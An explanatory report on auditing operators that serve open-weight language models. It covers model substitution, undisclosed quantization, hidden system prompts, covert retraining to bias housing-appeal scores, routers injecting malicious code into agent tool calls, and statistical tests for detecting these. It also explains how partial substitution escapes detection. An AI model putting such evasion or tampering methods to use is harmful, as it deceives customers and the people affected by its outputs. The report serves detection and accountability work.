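# Trusting an open-weight AI model that someone else runs: detecting dishonest operators, choosing auditors and holding operators to account

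## What people must take on trust when someone else runs the model

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model continues a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released one such model in 2026, Qwen3.8-27B. It has 27 billion weights, and its download page lists the commands for running it on one's own machine.

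Most people who use an open-weight model send their texts to an operator, a party that runs the model for others and controls the hardware, software and settings. In May 2026 OpenRouter's *Providers*, the public directory of one router (a service that passes each request to one of several operators), had 67 entries, though some of those companies serve only closed models of their own. The text an operator returns does not show what produced it. A smaller or coarser model costs less to run, so an operator has a reason to use one without telling users. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the endpoints (network addresses that accept requests) for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights.

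Suppose a county hires a contractor to screen appeals against housing-benefit decisions, and the contractor says it uses Qwen3.8-27B. For each appeal, the software returns a short summary and a score, which a county officer uses to decide which files get a full review. The county is the customer, and the appellant is a relying party, meaning someone the output affects. The appellant has no contract with the contractor, no access to the endpoint and few legal ways to get either, and may not know that a model processed the file.

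### How weights become an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 entries, some of them padding. At each step the model gives every token a probability of coming next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a model summarising an appeal has written "The applicant's evidence is", and only three continuations matter: "sufficient" with probability 0.6, "late" with 0.3 and "missing" with 0.1.

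The log probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, here −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a whole answer, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum. A token's surprisal is its log probability with the sign reversed, so "missing" would be the most surprising of the three. Log probabilities carry far more information about a model than its text does, but operators choose whether to report them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven services as of March 2025, of which seven reported some log probabilities and four reported none.

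The software picks the token in a separate step called sampling, which has its own settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares and rescales them, so "sufficient" rises from 0.6 to 0.78 and "missing" falls to 0.02. A presence penalty lowers the score of any token that the answer already contains. If the answer already contains "sufficient", a penalty of 1.5 lowers that word's probability in this example from 0.6 to 0.25, and "late" becomes the most likely word at 0.56. Qwen recommends a penalty of 1.5 for direct answers and none when the model reasons at length first. An appellant's summary can therefore change with the settings while the weights stay the same, and at any temperature above zero it can change between two identical runs.

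Quantization changes the weights themselves by storing them at lower precision. On a scale from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.3141 would be rounded to 0.3176 at 8 bits, which allow 256 evenly spaced values, and to 0.3333 at 4 bits, which allow only 16. Real formats divide the scale more cleverly, but they also give up precision to save memory. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits, which fits on much cheaper hardware. The model usually still works well, but how much quality it loses depends on the method and the prompt.

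### The path of one request

In the simplest case, the contractor runs the model on its own machines and is the operator. But the contractor may own only the application and buy the model's answers from another company. An appeal then has to go beyond the contractor to that company, which the county might not expect.

The county officer uploads the file to the contractor's application. The application extracts the text, puts the contractor's instructions in front of it, chooses the sampling settings and specifies which model to use. It holds the whole appeal, including income and medical details, and can shorten or reword any of it. It then sends the request to a router.

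Encryption protects the request between these stops but not at them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the sender's encrypted session and opens a new one towards the operator, so the prompt and the answer both exist in plain text inside the router. The sender cannot tell whether the router passed on the operator's response unchanged. A router also chooses which operator runs the model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, its default method weighs price, speed, refused requests, failures and the quality of tool calls (requests by the model for other software to do something), then picks at random among the better operators. If the first choice fails, another takes over unless the customer has switched this off. Two appeals sent on the same morning can therefore go to different companies. The routing software described in *vLLM Semantic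 Router* (2026) can rewrite a request, or answer it from a store of earlier responses so that it never reaches an operator. The client's program does not detect the routing layer.

Next, the operator may add its own default instructions. It then runs the weights, samples the tokens, applies any filters and returns the text through the same stops, each of which can alter it. The text usually comes with a model name and a token count, but these prove little because the middleman controls both the name and the invoice, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers*. If the officer notices that a summary omits a doctor's letter, nothing in the summary shows which stop lost it. The appellant, at the end of the chain, receives a decision letter.

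### Seven promises in one sentence

"We screen appeals with Qwen3.8-27B" sounds like one claim. A county that relies on it is relying on at least seven.

1. The model is the one named, and not a smaller relation, an older release, a member of another family or a retrained variant.
2. It runs at the precision that the customer has in mind. OpenRouter lets customers filter operators by precision, from 4 to 32 bits, and one of the permitted labels is "unknown". The difference matters for advertised test scores too. A model card that FriendliAI hosts for a quantized copy of Qwen3.8-27B carries a warning that Qwen measured the familiar benchmark results on the original weights and not on that copy.
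3. Nobody has added hidden instructions. Operators and applications routinely put a text in front of the user's (a system prompt), and one line in it, such as an order to treat missing papers as a sign of a weak case, could shift every score.
4. The sampling settings are the agreed ones. Sending a setting does not guarantee that it takes effect: where no operator of a model supports a requested output format, OpenRouter forwards the request anyway and the setting does nothing.
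5. The promised safety filters are on, and no undisclosed ones are. Filters sit outside the weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a basic difficulty of open-weight models that whoever runs them can disable such safeguards trivially. For the county, a missing filter might let through an instruction that someone has planted in an uploaded document. An unannounced one might suppress a summary because the appeal describes violence at home.
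6. The answer arrives as the model produced it.
7. Everyone on the path handles the data as agreed. OpenRouter stores no prompts by default, but it screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, and it samples a small number of prompts in order to categorise them. Each operator behind it has its own rules on retention and training, as OpenRouter also makes clear, and the router describes its labels for those rules as its "best knowledge" and not as a definitive source.

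Evidence for one of these promises is rarely evidence for another. The simplest check of identity is to ask the model what it is, but an operator can defeat that check by breaking the third promise and adding hidden instructions. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", questions about identity became much less reliable for telling which model was answering. Even a better identity test would not show the county what instructions the model had been given, since the right model can follow bad instructions. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested 20 routers that resell two closed models. They screened 3,332 responses for inserted harmful content and confirmed none, yet in the same round four of the routers returned tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden. Storage is even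 harder to check, because a company can return perfect answers while keeping every appeal it handles.

The inference fails in the other direction as well. If a test shows that the contractor's answers differ from those of the named model, the county knows that something differs, but not which promise has failed or whether any has. Cai and colleagues define an honest operator strictly: for every prompt $x$, each possible answer $y$ has the same probability as under the named model,

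$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x).$$

Real operators do not meet that definition unless someone fixes the settings first. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore uses a looser one, under which an operator is honest if its answers fit the named model in at least one of a set of legitimate configurations. The paper sorts 36 endpoints for two open-weight models into 26 plain ones and 10 special ones, which served 4-bit weights, documented a system prompt of their own or ignored the requested temperature. More than a quarter of the endpoints therefore differed from the plain case in ways that need not involve fraud. Because the sorting relied partly on the operators' own descriptions, it does not prove that the other 26 were plain.

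The looser definition seems right, but it leaves open which configurations count as legitimate. A contract can settle that in advance by stating the precision, settings and instructions. Without such terms, the contractor can explain almost any small deviation as an ordinary choice.

Customers may also be unable to tell from the returned text whether an operator meant to deceive them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes when one model is replaced by another, and the text may look identical in all three cases. Signs of cheating are mostly found in the operator's conduct: whether it disclosed the change, whether it repaired the fault once someone reported it, and whether it gave auditors better service than ordinary customers. An honest fault calls for a repair and perhaps a refund, so a county that treats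 every mismatch as fraud will end up punishing contractors for honest faults, such as those caused by a software update.

### What changes when the weights are public

An outsider checking a closed model can compare its answers only with those from the developer's own service. Wu and colleagues therefore had to send the same questions to the routers and to the official endpoints. With an open-weight model, the county, a university or a newspaper can download the weights, run a trusted reference copy and compare its answers with the contractor's. The copy also provides full log probabilities for any text, whether or not the contractor reports them.

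The comparison is reliable only if the settings match. *API-TAIL* reports that even a model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, so an auditor who left the penalty at zero could have wrongly accused the developer of misrepresenting its own model. The comparison also requires the prompt that the contractor sent and the output that came back. The appellant can download Qwen3.8-27B but has neither of these.

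Publishing a model's weights also helps dishonest operators. Anyone with the weights can train them a little further, for instance on a few thousand past appeals with harsh scores, and keep using the original name. The altered model would still behave mostly like the original. According to *CertClaim* (2026), tests that match a service's answers to the nearest known model can therefore give the wrong result, because a derivative of the claimed model matches the claimed model best, while a legitimate variant may match some other model better. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are released.

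A hash can identify which version of a model an operator has promised to run. It is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change, however small, gives a different one. Under the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding a second file with the same hash is computationally infeasible. Anyone can therefore check whether a file from the contractor is identical to the published weights by comparing their hashes. A quantized copy will fail that check even if the contractor disclosed it, so the hash on record has to be that of the file the contractor intends to run.

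A hash on record is the simplest form of commitment, a short published value that binds an operator to particular data. If the contractor publishes the hash of its weights on the day it signs, it cannot later pass off a different file as the original. To commit to something it wants to keep private, such as its instructions, the contractor appends a long random number to the text, so that nobody can find the text by guessing, and publishes the hash of both together. If a tribunal later demands the instructions, the contractor hands over the text and the number, and anyone can check them against the published hash. The commitment fixes what the contractor promised to run, but it takes other evidence to show that the contractor's machines had that file loaded when they scored a particular appeal.

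## How operators can cheat, and what has been found

Some dishonest operators want to save money or overcharge, and others want to influence what the answers say. The motive largely determines who is harmed. A contractor that runs a cheaper model than it charges for takes money from the county. A contractor that makes its software mark down appeals from tenants with old debts harms those tenants. The county may have no reason to complain, because it then pays for fewer full reviews.

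### A cheaper model under the advertised name

For models of the same design, the computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. A model with 9 billion weights therefore costs about a third as much to run as one with 27 billion, and an operator that charges for the larger model but runs the smaller one keeps the difference. The operator can also switch to the smaller model only when its machines are full, which saves it from buying more. A customer who tests the service when demand is low will then find nothing wrong.

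An operator can also save money without changing the weights. Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and those extra tokens cost money to produce. An operator that charges a fixed fee per answer can switch the reasoning off and deliver the right model in its weaker mode.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for substitution among what they call shadow APIs. An API lets one program use another. A shadow API sells access to well-known commercial models without documenting where its answers come from, often to people in countries that the developers do not serve. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, which found that such resellers get cheap access by abusing free trials, passing requests through unprotected customer-support bots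 and sometimes paying with stolen credit cards.

The researchers, most of them at the German security institute CISPA, began with code published alongside papers from two AI conferences and followed the network addresses they found there. They identified 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had shut down before the team wrote up its results. Between September and December 2025, the team audited three popular services in depth. It tested eight models on each, 24 endpoints in all, and sent the same questions, with the same settings, to the developers' own services.

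One of its checks was a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models and finds the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely. The method wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials when the team tried it on endpoints whose models were known. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result.

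The test is less reliable at identifying which model was running. Two of the services sold GPT-5 endpoints whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet on a hard mathematics test those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below OpenAI's own service, much closer than a model of that size should come. Four of the 11 mismatches also pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so they do not look like attempts to save on computing.

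The largest differences in accuracy were for Gemini-2.5-flash. Google's own service answered 83.82% of a set of medical examination questions correctly, while the three shadow APIs each answered about 37% correctly, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. On a test of legal reasoning the gap was 40 to 43 points. Yet all three endpoints had passed the fingerprint test for Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, though they could not confirm it. If they are right, the worst failure in the study came from a changed setting on the correct model, which an identity test alone would have missed.

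A substitute can also score nearly as well as the real model on the tests a customer is likely to try. One service claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 42.93% on a set of science questions, compared with 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. Only the mathematics test showed a clear gap, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

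Shadow APIs also harm people who never paid for them. A reader of one of the 187 papers may believe its results describe GPT-5 when some other model produced them. When tested with harmful requests, the shadow APIs sometimes gave more dangerous answers than the official services and sometimes safer ones, so a safety study run through them could overstate or understate the official model's risks.

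This study is mainly about resold closed models. Six of the 24 endpoints offered models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, and four of those six failed the fingerprint test. On two services, requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner got answers that resembled those of DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before answering. But the sellers were largely anonymous resellers, and the researchers could not tell whether they ran the weights or bought the answers. The overall failure rate of 45.83% is therefore a poor estimate for companies that openly host open-weight models. Audits of Llama hosts are better evidence for those companies.

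Those companies also know which model answered, while their customers see only a name and a price. A company that hosts open-weight models can swap in a different model more easily than a reseller can, because it controls the machines and can load any published model on them.

Paying more may not protect users from cheating. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between an endpoint's loss of accuracy and its price relative to the official one, though with 24 endpoints they could have missed a moderate relation. One service charged about seven times the official price for an endpoint that failed the fingerprint test. The seller of the supposed GPT-4o-mini charged 9% more than OpenAI.

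### Undisclosed quantization

A quantized model needs less memory, so an operator can serve more customers on each machine. Selling one is dishonest only if the operator presents it as the full-precision model. The temptation to do so is strong because the quantized copy will probably pass whatever checks the customer runs.

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, gives a reason to doubt those checks. He tested Qwen3.6-27B, from the same series as the county's model, in its original 16-bit form and in versions that averaged 5.2, 2.8 and 1.1 bits per weight. At every precision, the model refused about 98% of harmful requests and gave the unbiased answer to about 97% of multiple-choice questions that test for stereotyping.

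He then gave the compressed versions open-ended requests in eight languages. In one, a landlord asks about tenants who are behind on the rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. An AI model from another company flagged stereotypes in 23.8% of the answers at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits.

These figures barely rise, and Ferrara cautions in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that more compression does not reliably make a model more biased. The trend depends on the judge. With a small judge from the Qwen family, the stereotype rate was far lower but rose with compression, from 4.2% to 5.3% and then 7.8%. On a different set of open-ended prompts, the rate rose with both judges when the model was compressed from 5.2 to 2.8 bits. With the independent judge, it rose from 13.5% to 23.0%. In five smaller models from other developers, the differences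 between 8-bit and 2-bit versions were too small to distinguish from chance.

A more important limitation for the county is that Ferrara did not run the open-ended stereotype test on the uncompressed model. That model might also have produced stereotypes in a quarter of its answers, so quantization may not be the cause, although Ferrara writes that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased". The results do show that a model can pass refusal and multiple-choice checks and still produce many stereotypes when it writes freely.

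He also offers an explanation of how compression could damage one kind of behaviour and spare another. Rounding the weights slightly shifts the score of every possible next token. Suppose that an unbiased continuation leads a stereotyped one by a margin $m$, and that rounding changes this lead by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the stereotyped continuation overtakes it is

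$$P(\text{overtake}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A lead of three standard deviations is lost about once in 740 cases, and a lead of half a standard deviation in 31% of them. Each bit removed doubles $\sigma$, so with one bit fewer the safer lead shrinks to 1.5 standard deviations and is lost in about 7% of cases. Training teaches models to refuse harmful requests by a wide margin, Ferrara argues, but rarely teaches them directly to avoid stereotypes in free text. The argument is plausible, but he checked it against only three data points and treats the agreement as consistent with the theory and no more.

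A contractor could truthfully report that its compressed copy passed the usual safety tests, even though none of them covered free text like the housing appeal summaries that the county officer reads. Ferrara concludes that an evaluation holds only for the exact version tested.

Labels such as "4-bit" do not identify that version. The copy that averaged 5.2 bits per weight was labelled 4-bit, and the one that averaged 2.8 was labelled 2-bit, because these formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. A contract that promises "4-bit" therefore permits many different files unless it also records the file's hash.

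### Hidden instructions and retraining

Hidden instructions cost an operator almost nothing, and it might use them to promote a product or to save tokens by shortening answers. Suppose the county pays the contractor a bonus for every appeal that an officer closes without a full review. Adding one line that tells the model to distrust undated evidence would earn the contractor more bonuses. The county would pay for worse screening, some appellants would lose a review they should have had, and the contractor could still truthfully say that it used Qwen3.8-27B.

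Retraining the model takes more effort than giving it a written instruction, since the operator needs examples and computing time, but it leaves no instruction for a tribunal to demand. It can also confine the change to a narrow set of cases. Someone outside the contract may pay for the change. For instance, a landlords' association might pay the operator to score its members' tenants lower. Each tenant sees only one decision, which may look reasonable by itself, so someone would have to compare many decisions to notice the pattern.

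An operator can also combine retraining with quantization. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024, in work that Ferrara cites, that an attacker can exploit quantization so that the model a user evaluates differs from the one the user deploys. A county that tests the full-precision file could approve a model that misbehaves only once the contractor has quantized it.

The field studies do not report how often operators do either of these things. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that output-based tests cannot show whether a substitute model is a retrained version, a compressed one or another release, and that they may not reveal an undisclosed change to the prompt. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that operators behave well.

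### Altered answers

An operator may edit an answer on its way to the user for the same reasons it would add a hidden instruction, or to steal when the answer tells a computer what to do. Agents are programs that let a model act through tool calls, for example to install software or change files. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that a router that modifies a response sent to an agent can alter the software project itself as well as the text a developer reads.

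In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into agents' tool calls. Two routers hid their misbehaviour by acting only under certain conditions, so a short test could have missed it. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Such a router can harm the developer who chose it and anyone whose data or passwords the agent can access.

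The shares come to 2% of the free routers and just under 4% of the paid ones, although the second figure rests on a single case. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that the researchers counted a router as malicious only if it replaced part of a tool call with a command or software package under an attacker's control. This strict count left out milder edits and anything the tests failed to trigger. The sample, however, came from online marketplaces and public lists and excluded enterprise services, so the shares are weak evidence about an established company with a contract and a reputation to lose.

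Public weights do not prevent this kind of cheating, because it happens outside the model. The county's software only writes summaries and scores, so the equivalent for an appellant would be a deleted sentence or a changed number. The appellant would suffer even if the operator that ran the model were honest.

### Inflated token counts

Many services charge by the token, and the operator counts the tokens. If it bills 500 tokens for a 400-token answer, it earns 25% more for that answer at no extra cost. It can also inflate the bill without miscounting by instructing the model to write at length, so that the customer pays for many useless tokens.

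Open weights help here because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is also public. The county can recount the tokens in any text it receives, but not those in reasoning the operator keeps hidden or in instructions the operator added to the prompt and billed as input.

Zhang and colleagues compared how much token counts varied on the shadow APIs and on the official services. In 10 of 48 comparisons, the shadow API's counts varied more than twice as much as the official ones. In another 10, they varied at least 20% less, which the researchers think could mean that someone was cutting answers short. Neither pattern proves false billing, since a different model or setting would also change answer length.

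### Honest faults and how to tell them from cheating

Software faults can produce many of the same symptoms as cheating. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and keeps their weights closed, gave an unusually detailed account of three such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). They lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. According to the postmortem, one fault was a routing error that at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how traffic was distributed then made the error worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool in that period had at least one request misrouted. Anyone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too.

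Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and it sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. In the earlier example of the appeal summary, discarding "sufficient" raises the chance of "late" from 30% to 75%. The summary would then probably describe the appellant's evidence as late instead of sufficient, although nobody had changed the weights, the prompt or the advertised settings.

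The routing error would have looked to customers much like part-time substitution, since some of them got worse answers at certain hours and others noticed nothing. Its reach also depended on where they bought the model, and on Amazon's service it never affected more than 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4. A difference between two hosts of the same model can therefore come entirely from a fault.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. Tech Trenches, a software blog, notes that Anthropic made a similar admission in April 2026 about a different fault. An operator may therefore sincerely say that its tests found no problem when there is one.

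Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers cannot confirm that, and the account comes from the party with the most to lose. But the account contains details that others could have contradicted, including dates, the proportions affected and a compiler fault that Anthropic reproduced and shared with the compiler's engineers. Anthropic had posted dated entries in a public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), before it published the full explanation.

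A county that suspected its contractor of cheating would want several kinds of evidence. It could begin by checking whether the contractor gained from the suspected fault. There is no reason to expect an accidental fault to follow the contractor's costs, so it looks suspicious if answers get cheaper to produce whenever demand is high. This is weak evidence by itself, because software under heavy load also fails more often.

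Testing whether the deviation depends on who is asking gives better evidence. An auditor can send the same requests from an account that the contractor knows belongs to an auditor and from an ordinary one, in random order and at random times. The random timing matters because honest faults can also come and go. Anthropic's compiler fault, for example, appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. If the known auditor still gets better answers over many trials, the difference is unlikely to be accidental. The behaviour of the two routers that misbehaved only under chosen conditions is also unlikely to be accidental, because somebody had to write those conditions.

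The contractor's own records could settle the matter. Deployment logs show when a different file went onto the machines and who approved it, and invoices show what hardware or outside services the contractor paid for. These records are convincing only if the contractor could not have written them after the accusation, which it can help show by publishing a hash of its log every day. The county and the appellant will usually need a contract or a court order to see the log itself.

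An operator's conduct after a complaint also matters, because it can turn a mistake into deception. A contractor that compressed its model in good faith and forgot to say so has made a mistake. If it learns of the mistake in March and still advertises full precision in June, it is deceiving the county, whatever it originally intended. The date an operator learned of a problem can therefore matter as much as the date the problem began.

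Outside tests seldom show whether an operator meant to deceive. When Zhang and colleagues speak of a "deceptive model claim", they mean that a service sold one model while its answers matched another, and they say that this does not establish the operator's intent. Intent affects what penalty a contractor deserves, but it should not affect whether an appellant whose file went through the wrong model gets a new review. To provide those reviews, the county has to know which appeals were affected. If the contractor has no reliable logs, the county may have to review them all.

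## Testing an operator from outside by its answers

A county that cannot rely on its contractor's logs can still examine the contractor's answers. A single answer proves little, because an honest operator may summarise the same appeal differently on two occasions. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but answers can still differ between operators. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

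An auditor therefore has to collect many answers from both the operator and the reference copy, and test whether the two sets come from the same probability distribution. The auditor assumes that they do unless the sets differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The test's detection rate is the share of real substitutions it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest operators it flags.

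### Model Equality Testing step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the test that later papers compare theirs with. The auditor first chooses prompts. In their simulations, the researchers used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected 250 continuations from the suspect model and 250 from the reference copy, an average of ten per prompt from each.

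The auditor then measures how far apart the two sets are, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')].$$

$P$ is the reference copy's distribution, $Q$ is the operator's, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $k$ scores the similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues compute $k$ by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

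In the earlier summary that begins "The applicant's evidence is", the reference copy's next word is "sufficient", "late" or "missing" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the contractor secretly runs a cheaper model, those probabilities might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Two answers from the reference copy agree on this word with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Two from the cheaper model agree with probability 0.38, and one from each with probability 0.35. The MMD is 0.46 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.14.

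Even for an honest operator, the MMD estimated from a limited number of answers is rarely zero. To learn how large it gets by chance, the auditor mixes all 500 answers, splits them at random into two new sets of 250 and computes the MMD again. Shuffling removes any difference between the sources, so any remaining difference is due to chance. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and concludes that the distributions differ if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the original. This procedure, called a permutation test, keeps false alarms to about 5%. An auditor with plenty of computing power can instead measure chance variation by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference copy, as Gao and colleagues did for their main results. This may catch more substitutions.

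Across quantized and watermarked versions of five models, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%, but results varied widely. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) The test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B every time but an 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely more often than it wrongly flagged the original. For Gemma-2-9B, it detected even the 4-bit version only 12% of the time. When a different model replaced the original, the test detected it almost every time, except within the Llama family, where the rate could fall to about 75%.

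The researchers could also detect retraining. After Llama-3-8B had made a single pass through 1,000 examples, they could detect the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. If a contractor retrained its model on old appeals, the change might therefore be detectable in answers to prompts that have nothing to do with housing.

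### What the test found among companies hosting Llama

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, so they ran a reference copy at each precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They also lowered the limit on false alarms to 1% and repeated each test on ten samples. An endpoint failed if at least half of the repetitions found a difference.

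Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale had no failures, though Anyscale had only one endpoint in the study. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper. The team published the answers and code so that others can repeat the analysis.

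Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3-8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. In the published examples, Perplexity's continuations resembled one another more closely than the reference copy's did. A lower temperature than requested could have that effect, but the test cannot identify the cause.

With a 1% limit, chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. Wrong assumptions about the settings are a more serious worry. The software wraps each prompt in text called a template before the model reads it, and the standard template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that the input token counts the services reported didn't match this template, so the researchers switched to an older one that did. If they had missed the mismatch, they could have flagged honest hosts.

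On the most expensive endpoint, an audit run with one set of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93. A county could afford to repeat such a test every week, and it would need to, because results from one summer are weak evidence of what a company runs now.

### When only a tenth of the answers are substituted

Suppose the contractor now sends the cheaper model only one request in ten, chosen at random, instead of every request. The probabilities of "sufficient", "late" and "missing" become 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, which is nine tenths of the reference copy's figures plus one tenth of the cheaper model's. Each probability is a tenth as far from the reference copy's as before. Because the MMD is a squared distance, it falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, from 0.14 to 0.0014.

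With 250 answers from each side, an auditor who flags estimates above about 0.0095 would wrongly flag an honest contractor in 5% of audits. The auditor would almost always catch full substitution, which puts the estimate far above that threshold. Substituting a tenth of the answers typically leaves the estimate well below it, and the auditor would flag the contractor in only about 10% of audits. Raising that detection rate to 80% would take roughly 4,500 answers from each side. In general, if the substituted share falls to a tenth, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many answers to be equally sure.

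A real test has more evidence because it uses many tokens per answer, but mixing weakens it in the same way. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-weight Llama models into answers from the originals. They chose large models because the test had detected full substitution better in them than in small ones. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

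An operator that substitutes a tenth of its answers saves only a tenth as much money as one that substitutes all of them, so mixing is a poor way to save money. It better suits an operator that wants to harm particular people. If one appellant in ten has rent arrears, a contractor can mark down every appellant with arrears while nine tenths of its answers remain genuine.

### Using one answer to each ordinary prompt

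Repeating the same prompt ten times makes a test expensive and easy for the operator to notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the operator. They take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and generate 100 answers to each with the reference copy.

The method scores every answer by how predictable its tokens are under the reference copy. At each step, the copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least probable. In the housing example, "sufficient" has rank 1, "late" rank 2 and "missing" rank 3. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. If the operator runs the named model with the same settings, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 reference scores, so over many prompts the positions should be spread evenly.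 Scores from another model tend to bunch, for instance near the top if it often picks tokens that the reference copy rates as unlikely. A standard statistical test then checks whether the positions are spread evenly.

The auditor needs the operator's text but not its log probabilities. The ranks come from the reference copy, so the method works only for models whose weights the auditor can run.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with that of Gao and colleagues, giving each test 100 answers from the operator. They averaged the detection rate over every proportion of substituted answers, from none to all. For 4-bit versions, their test averaged 39% on Gemma, 59% on Mistral and 64% on Llama, while the older test averaged 21%, 50% and 63%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions. Both were much better at detecting hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety training,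 with their test averaging 86% to 90% and the older test 75% to 82%.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the same model on a different type of Nvidia processor. Their test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials, somewhat above the intended 5%, and the older test flagged it in 8% to 14%.

A formatting fault on a live service caused another kind of false alarm. The older test flagged Hugging Face's copy of Mistral in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer. The older test compares texts position by position, so the missing space shifted everything after it. Once they restored the space, the older test flagged the copy in 21% of trials. An auditor who had published the first result would have wrongly accused the company of changing its model.

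### Fingerprints from one-word answers

In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner reduces the answers to a single word. He asks models in four languages for a random number, colour, animal or city, or for the result of a coin flip. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When he asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53, and Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time.

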